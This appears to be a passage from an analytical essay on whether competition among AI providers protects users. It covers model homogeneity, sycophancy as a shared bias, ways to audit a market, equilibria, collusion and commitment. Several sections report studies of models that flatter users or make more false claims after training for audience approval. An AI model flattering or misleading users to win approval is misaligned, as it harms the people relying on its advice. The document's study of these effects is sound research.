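Models also resemble each other when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto. They measured similarity by converting each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Average similarity between different models ranged from 71 to 82 per cent, and some models from different companies produced identical phrases.

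*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is close to zero, though they say in the revised version of their paper that this isn't a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues took pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20 to 32 per cent of them already passed the original threshold of 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither team has a usable human comparison, so it is unknown whether people would produce more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but suspected that language models had written most of the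 submissions.

Even a large excess would be weak evidence for or against the convex hull condition. In the earlier example of two drug makers, both companies can end up telling the doctor the truth, so their models give identical answers even though their commercial biases are opposed. Two models can also argue for the same sponsor's drug in quite different words.

Evidence about how models rate answers is more relevant. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to rate each of a large set of responses. Language models and reward models matched these ratings less well where people's tastes differed, even when the responses were of similar overall quality. A reward model scores responses during training, so it is close to an explicit utility function. If every developer's reward model tracks a consensus taste, the utility of a user with unusual tastes may lie outside the convex hull. The result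 doesn't establish this, because reward models that all fit such a user badly could still err in different directions, leaving the user's utility inside the hull.

Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. This is a preference about answers, and it could become more uniform across companies as their models grow more alike.

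Sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, could be a more serious shared bias, because every company that trains on users' approval has some reason to produce it. Suppose each provider puts half its utility on the right treatment and half on the treatment the doctor already favours. When her first choice is wrong, a provider gets 1/2 whether she keeps it or changes to the right one. No provider gains by changing her mind, and she loses 1 if she keeps her choice, so $\varepsilon$ is 1/2. The two drug makers with an even split had biases of the same size, but theirs cancelled. Measurements of shared factual errors or similar wording can't show how common this pattern is. A direct test would give models from several companies the same cases, vary only the opinion the user expresses, and compare how far each model's answer moves towards that opinion.

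### Auditing a market

Collina and colleagues leave open how to test whether an existing set of models meets the condition. The linear programme behind the unanimity test suggests a procedure.

1. Choose one task and list the actions, including any that earn no provider money, such as prescribing no drug. Leaving these out can hide a shared bias.
2. Ask the user to rate every action in a sample of realistic cases, and to rate some of them twice. The repeated ratings show how much of the error comes from her own inconsistency.
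3. Estimate how much each provider gains from each action in each case.
4. Find the best weights on half of the cases. On the other half, measure the remaining error and look for changes that hurt the user and that no provider would oppose.
5. Repeat the test with each provider left out in turn, to see whether the result depends on one company.

The third step is the hardest. Asking a model to rate the actions, as the survey fits in effect do, shows only its stated ratings, which may differ from what its company wants. An auditor could change a medically irrelevant detail, such as the name of a drug's maker, and see whether the recommendation changes. But a company with a strong bias could pass this test, because it may deploy a truthful model to avoid losing the doctor to competitors. So the auditor also needs to know what the company earns from each action.

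A language model shouldn't stand in for the user at the second step. If it shares the providers' biases, as GPT-4.1 mini must have done in the ETHICS test, the audit will understate the error a real user would face.

Counting providers cannot replace this work. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers may overstate how diverse a set of models is, and recommends checking any measure of diversity against actual failures. For the convex hull condition, that would mean checking whether users make better decisions in markets with a smaller measured error. Kim and colleagues urge leaderboards to track correlations between models routinely, using data the leaderboards already collect. To learn much about utilities this way, leaderboards would also need to collect ratings of actions.

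If a doctor is right 70 per cent of the time alone and would be right 90 per cent of the time with an aligned provider, the guarantee improves on no advice only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.1. The strongest evidence against the condition would be a set of common cases in which she prefers one action but every provider benefits at least as much from another. If switching to the other action in those cases could lower her utility by more than 0.2, averaged over all cases, the guarantee would not improve on no advice.

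An error that stops falling as the market grows would also be evidence against it. Suppose the random part of each provider's error has a variance of 0.09. The table gives the mean squared error of a plain average, with and without a shared bias of 0.1.

| Providers | Random errors only | With a shared bias of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 9 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 90 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

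The error falls steeply in both columns up to nine providers, so the improvement that Collina and colleagues found with nine models is compatible with either market. Beyond nine, adding providers of the same kind barely reduces the error in the second market, and only a provider that leans in the opposite direction would reduce it much further.

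## Do providers and users behave as the theorems require?

The user can get poor advice even if the providers' utilities fit hers exactly. The guarantees also assume that each provider responds to its rivals, acts on its own and cares about what the user does. She must be able to tell which models serve her well, and those models must keep behaving as they did when she judged them. Some of these assumptions are much more likely to hold than others.

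### Providers that respond to each other

Collina and colleagues use the courtroom example to prove that the convex hull condition isn't enough unless the providers react to each other. When each lawyer kept the rule that would suit him if he were the judge's only adviser, which Collina and colleagues call an oblivious rule, the judge did no better than she would have without advice. A user who puts the same question to four chatbots may be in the judge's position if each company designed its model without considering what she would hear from the others.

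Collina and colleagues simulated small selection games to see what such reactions achieve. The games had three to six states, up to nine actions and five or six providers. Each provider's rule names one action for each state. A rival can replace the user's current provider only by offering a rule that is better for both the user and itself. Each change therefore leaves the user better off, and because there are finitely many rules, the changes must eventually stop.

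One of their made-up tables shows how this works. In medical terms, suppose there are three equally likely diseases. Each has its own best treatment, worth 0.92 to the doctor. A general treatment is worth 0.78 for any of them, and the wrong specific treatment is worth 0.10. Provider 1 likes the right treatment for disease 1, but prefers the general treatment to the right one for the other two. Providers 2 and 3 feel the same way about diseases 2 and 3. (The original table has two further providers.)

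| Diseases for which the doctor learns the right treatment | Doctor | Provider 1 | Provider 2 | Provider 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.780 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.827 | 0.783 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.873 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.300 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.920 | 0.383 | 0.383 | 0.383 |

If all three providers are silent, provider 1 gains by naming the treatment for disease 1. Provider 2 can then win the doctor over by copying that rule and adding disease 2, and provider 3 can do the same with disease 3. Each gains from its own move, but all three end up worse off than when they were silent. Without provider 3, the process could stop at the third row.

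Collina and colleagues also searched for the equilibrium worst for the user. If the providers she ignores copy the one she uses, the equilibrium still holds, so the researchers had to check only cases in which every provider deploys the same rule. Her utility never fell below the theoretical bound, with $\varepsilon$ measured over the outcomes that can arise. It sometimes equalled the bound, so no better general bound exists, but it was usually higher. Her worst-case utility tended to rise as providers joined, and in most cases two providers served her significantly better than one.

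These games are weak evidence about severe misalignment. In the game based on film ratings, a provider that always recommended its own favourite would leave the average viewer at most 0.02 worse off in any genre. The simulated providers also know their rivals' rules exactly and can work out their own best replies, which real companies may be unable to do.

### Whether companies can find an equilibrium

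*Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the user hears every provider, even two providers make the problem hard. Finding one provider's best reply to the other, or even a close approximation, is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. This is because each message from the rival leaves the user with a different belief, so a provider needs a single rule that works across many possible beliefs.

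Finding an equilibrium can also be hard. Hossain and colleagues show that it is PPAD-hard, roughly as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game. This holds even with two providers, two states and four actions, if the providers have many possible messages and the user has more than one best action in some state.

These are worst-case results, and some equilibria are easy to find. If the user has a unique best action in every state, the providers can identify it together. With 100 treatments and three providers, for example, each provider needs only ten possible messages. The messages can work like two digits and a checksum, so any two identify the treatment and no provider can change the outcome alone.

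The selection game also avoids the main difficulty, because the user hears only one model. A provider looks for its preferred rule among those that serve her better than her current model. If the user has no private information and hears a single message, this problem is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. A long conversation about a complicated world would still be hard to optimise.

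Real companies may make small changes and keep those that work. This can lead to a local equilibrium, in which no provider gains from a small change but one might gain from a large one. Hossain and colleagues trained neural networks to find local equilibria in randomly generated games. The senders typically did better in these equilibria than under full revelation. The receiver can't have done better, since full revelation gives her the most she can get.

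The convex hull theorems don't cover local equilibria, because their proofs assume that a provider can switch all the way to the aligned provider's rule. Suppose each lawyer in the courtroom tosses a coin to decide whether to report "guilty" or "innocent". The judge learns nothing and convicts everyone. If the defence lawyer makes his reports slightly more truthful, her belief in guilt after the report "innocent" falls slightly below 2/3, and she still convicts. Her verdict doesn't change until he reports "innocent" for two thirds of the innocent and only one third of the guilty, which lowers that belief to 1/2. Small steps therefore gain him nothing, and the prosecutor already has what he wants. The judge stays at 5/3 although the convex hull condition holds exactly.

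### Agreements between providers

The table of treatments also shows why providers might prefer not to compete. If all three agreed to stay silent, each would get 0.700 instead of 0.383, and the doctor would get 0.78 instead of 0.92. But provider 1 could gain by breaking the agreement, so it would last only if the others could detect a breach and respond.

When the convex hull condition holds exactly, the providers can't all gain from an agreement that hurts the user, because any change that hurts her also hurts at least one of them. But this protection disappears if one provider can pay another. The two heavily biased drug makers each get a utility of 5/8 when the doctor knows which drug works. If both stay silent and she prescribes A to everyone, the maker of A gains 1/4 and the maker of B loses 1/2. If a unit of utility is worth more than twice as much money to the maker of A as to the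 maker of B, the maker of A can pay its rival to stay silent and both companies come out ahead.

Checking the convex hull condition wouldn't reveal this danger, because the condition doesn't depend on the scale of each provider's utility, while the feasibility of a bribe depends on how much money each company has at stake. An auditor would therefore need to look at the companies' profits and any payments between them as well as the weights.

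A merger can help or hurt the doctor, depending on what the buyer acquires. If the maker of drug A buys its rival outright, it profits from both drugs. As long as neither drug is worth more than twice as much to it as the other, it wants the doctor to prescribe the right one and will have its model advise her truthfully. If it buys only the rival's model, it still profits from drug A alone, and it now controls both of the models she consults.

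The bit-guessing model of Yachbes and Tardos shows how little such an adviser may help. The user wants to guess $n$ bits correctly, and the AI system wants her to guess 1 every time. Yachbes and Tardos bound her expected score by $(n+R_0)/2$, where $R_0$ is what she could score unaided, and this bound has a short proof. Let $p_i$ be the probability that bit $i$ is 1, and let $R$ and $S$ be the expected scores of the user and the system.

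1. On each bit, the two scores together are at most 1 plus the bit's true value. Adding up over all bits gives $R+S\le n+\sum_i p_i$.

2. The system can always use the following trick. It draws a second string at random from the prior and shows the user both strings without revealing which is real. Wherever at least one string has a 1, she thinks a 1 is at least as likely as a 0, and with ties going to the system she guesses 1. This happens on bit $i$ with probability
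$$1-(1-p_i)^2\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(\min\{1,2p_i\}+p_i\big).$$
The system's best rule does at least this well, so $S\ge\tfrac12\sum_i\big(\min\{1,2p_i\}+p_i\big)$.

3. Put the two inequalities together:
$$R\;\le\; n-\tfrac12\sum_i\big(\min\{1,2p_i\}-p_i\big)\;=\;n-\tfrac12\sum_i\min\{p_i,1-p_i\}.$$
The last sum is the number of bits she would expect to get wrong unaided, $n-R_0$, so $R\le(n+R_0)/2$.

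With 20 bits that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the user scores 10 unaided and at most 15 with the system. She gains nothing if the bits are independent, and Yachbes and Tardos also show that she gains little if they are only slightly dependent. For example, if every string is at least 95 per cent as likely as it would be with independent bits, she gains at most one point out of 20. A single owner who wants the same answer whatever the truth can therefore leave a user who asks many unrelated questions almost no better off than if she had asked no one.

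### Providers that want to be chosen

In the theorems, a provider cares about which action the user takes. AI companies also want customers and revenue. As the selection game showed, a fee for being chosen would strengthen a provider's incentive to serve a user who picks the best model. Conditions are less favourable when a company's quality depends on how many customers it has, or when companies can win users over with something other than good advice.

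*Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) studies two platforms that learn from their users and each try to attract as many users as possible. When there is only one user, competition gives her the best algorithm available. When there are many users and the platforms don't share data, the outcome for users can range from what the best algorithm could offer one user alone to the best they could achieve together.

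For example, suppose the best algorithm is worth 0.9 to each user when it learns from all users, but only 0.6 when it learns from one. A platform that already has all the users can keep them with a worse algorithm that is worth 0.6 to each. No user gains by switching alone, so a rival with the best algorithm attracts no one. In the convex hull theorems, any provider can match the aligned provider's rule immediately, but this rival would need the users before its algorithm could be worth 0.9.

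Sharing data removes the larger platform's advantage, but each user would then prefer that others try the uncertain options and share what they learn. A platform that experiments as much as would be best for everyone can therefore lose users to one that experiments less. In examples with one safe and one risky option, Jagadeesan and colleagues find that every symmetric equilibrium gives users less than they could achieve together.

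In *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026), platforms choose which model to license from a common pool. Each user goes to the platform whose model suits her best, and a platform's payoff is its share of users weighted by how well it serves them. The following example has two platforms and two equally common types of user.

| Model | Value to type A | Value to type B |
|---|---|---|
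| 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 3 (new) | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Before model 3 arrives, one platform licenses model 1 and the other model 2, and the average user gets 0.85. Model 3 is slightly better for type A, so the first platform switches to it. The second platform would get 0.40 by keeping all the type B users with model 2, but it gets 0.42 by also licensing model 3 and sharing both types. The average user then gets 0.84, so adding a model has left users slightly worse off, whereas under the convex hull condition a new provider can never increase the alignment error.

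The loss is small, and it depends on each platform having to offer everyone the same ready-made model. A platform that could license model 3 for type A and model 2 for type B would serve type A better than before and type B just as well. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with image models, adding platforms made users better off, though never as well off as they could have been. In some of their markets the platforms never settle, since each keeps switching models in response to the other, so guarantees about equilibrium don't apply to what users get.

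If users can't check what they are told, competing for their approval may reward false claims. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different backgrounds, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the more popular version. In a second method, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

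El and Zou used GPT-4o to check the messages for false claims and other harmful content. The table gives results for the second method, with the gain in win rate measured against the untrained model.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
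| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, despite instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model invented a silicone case that was not in the product description. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

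This doesn't show that the false claims persuaded people. GPT-4o found misrepresentation in fewer than 3 per cent of that model's pitches, so most of its appeal must have come from something else. The Qwen model made more false sales claims while gaining almost nothing, and the Llama model's social media posts became more popular and more accurate.

The experiment also omits what the theorems rely on. The audience never used the products or learned how often each model lied, and no rival pointed out the lies. A monopolist that trained its model on sales figures might have produced the same behaviour. The results are better evidence about training on approval than about competition between providers whose customers learn from experience.

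### Users who prefer agreement

The selection theorem can tolerate some misjudgement by the user. Suppose her estimate of how much any model would help her is wrong by at most $\beta$, and let $N$ be the utility she actually gets in equilibrium. The model she chose looks worth at most $N+\beta$ to her, and the others look no better. A provider that switched to the aligned provider's rule would look worth at least $V^*-\beta$. If $N$ were below $V^*-2\beta$, she would choose that provider, and the original proof would show that $N$ is at least $V^*-2\varepsilon$. Therefore

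$$N\;\ge\;V^*-2\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\}.$$

The bound doesn't add the two errors together, so the original guarantee holds in full if the user's error in judging models is no larger than the market's error in matching her utility. But if a model can make itself look 0.2 better than it is, the bound allows a loss of 0.4.

Several recent experiments suggest that agreement can have this effect. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of a sycophantic model's responses 9 per cent higher on average than that of a model that flattered them less. They also had more confidence in its competence and integrity, although the study found that sycophancy could harm their judgement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective AI system as less respectful than an ordinary system and two sycophantic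 ones.

An experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) closely resembles the selection game. The researchers asked 500 people to discuss a personal matter with three unlabelled AI systems: one that agreed with the user, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged the user's views. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the system that agreed. People who chose it were more likely than others to say that their chosen system understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging system were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

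All three systems had the same instructions about tone and differed only in how they responded to the user's views, so the appeal came from agreement. A truthful competitor can't always offer that, and being equally warm may not win these users back. The measured sycophancy discussed above is a bias that providers may share, but here the pressure comes from users, so even a provider that doesn't want to flatter them may have to do so to keep them.

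People may also value feeling understood for its own sake. A user who chooses the agreeable system for that reason isn't necessarily making a mistake, but her choice doesn't fit the theorem, which counts only the quality of the action she takes afterwards. In another of the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people rated a sycophantic system higher than a neutral one for emotional support, but not significantly higher for practical advice and new perspectives. A user who chose between them for comfort might get worse advice without being mistaken about what she was choosing.

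Longer use didn't correct users' preference for sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging system, or to none, for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic system consistently found their conversations more helpful than the other users did and were more willing to act on the advice. They also became less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral system (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A user who judged the system by how helpful each conversation felt would have missed this effect.

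None of these results shows how well people choose a model for a task with a measurable outcome. Personal advice often has no right answer, and participants in the choice experiment could judge the models only from short conversations. A hospital can compare recommendations with what later happened to patients, which should give it a much smaller $\beta$ than an individual asking about a quarrel with a friend. The selection theorem is therefore more believable for organisations that test models on their own cases than for people who choose a companion or confidant.

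A user who consults every model has a harder task, because she must know each model's rule, combine all the answers correctly and choose the best action. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this is computationally implausible and call for protocols that don't depend on it.

### Models that change after release

All the convex hull guarantees assume that providers commit to their rules. In the courtroom example, the advice is perfect with this commitment and useless without it.

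Suppose the lawyers can't commit. Each learns whether the defendant is guilty and then says whatever suits him, so their messages are cheap talk. The prosecutor always wants a conviction, and the defence lawyer always wants an acquittal. The judge can respond only to what she hears, so the lawyers face the same contest over her verdict whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. By the minimax theorem, which applies to two players with directly opposed aims, that contest leads to the same probability of conviction, $v$, in both cases.

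Her verdict is then unrelated to the defendant's guilt, and her expected utility is

$$\tfrac23(1+v)+\tfrac13(2-v)\;=\;\tfrac43+\tfrac v3\;\le\;\tfrac53 .$$

She can always get 5/3 by convicting everyone, so she gets that in every equilibrium. Longer conversations don't help, because the contest is the same in both cases. With commitment, the same two lawyers gave her 2.

The same reasoning applies to the two drug makers. If less than half of each company's utility depends on the doctor prescribing the right drug, each wants her to prescribe its own drug even when that drug fails. Without commitment, she is right only half the time. If at least half depends on the right drug, neither company gains by lying to her, so there is an honest equilibrium, but there is also one in which she ignores them both. With commitment and the selection game, she is right every time as long as the share is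 positive. Commitment therefore matters most when the providers are badly misaligned, which is also when the convex hull condition seems most attractive compared with full alignment.

Real AI products lie between these extremes. A model whose weights stay fixed for several months is committed for that period, and a downloaded copy is committed for as long as the user keeps it. But the company that hosts a model can change its instructions or replace it without notice, and then what users learned about the old version may no longer apply.

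A provider can remain committed even when its model has memory, because a fixed rule can specify how the model will use everything it remembers, just as it specifies how the model will use the earlier part of a conversation. But the user has much more behaviour to learn, and tests with a new account may reveal little about how the model will treat her after a year. Commitment fails when the provider, or an agent pursuing its own aims, can choose its answers afresh in each case.

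Even without commitment, providers can give honest advice if the user is able to check the evidence, or if the providers' biases concern different parts of the decision, as with the drug company and the hospital company. A provider may also tell the truth to protect its reputation, if it expects to gain more from future users than from misleading the present one.

Long contracts weaken that incentive. If a hospital tests several models and then signs a one-year contract, the providers compete only to win the contract. If the winner can then change its model, it is effectively a lone adviser until the contract ends. To keep the benefit of competition, the hospital would need the right either to keep using the version it tested or to retest after each update and leave if the results get worse.
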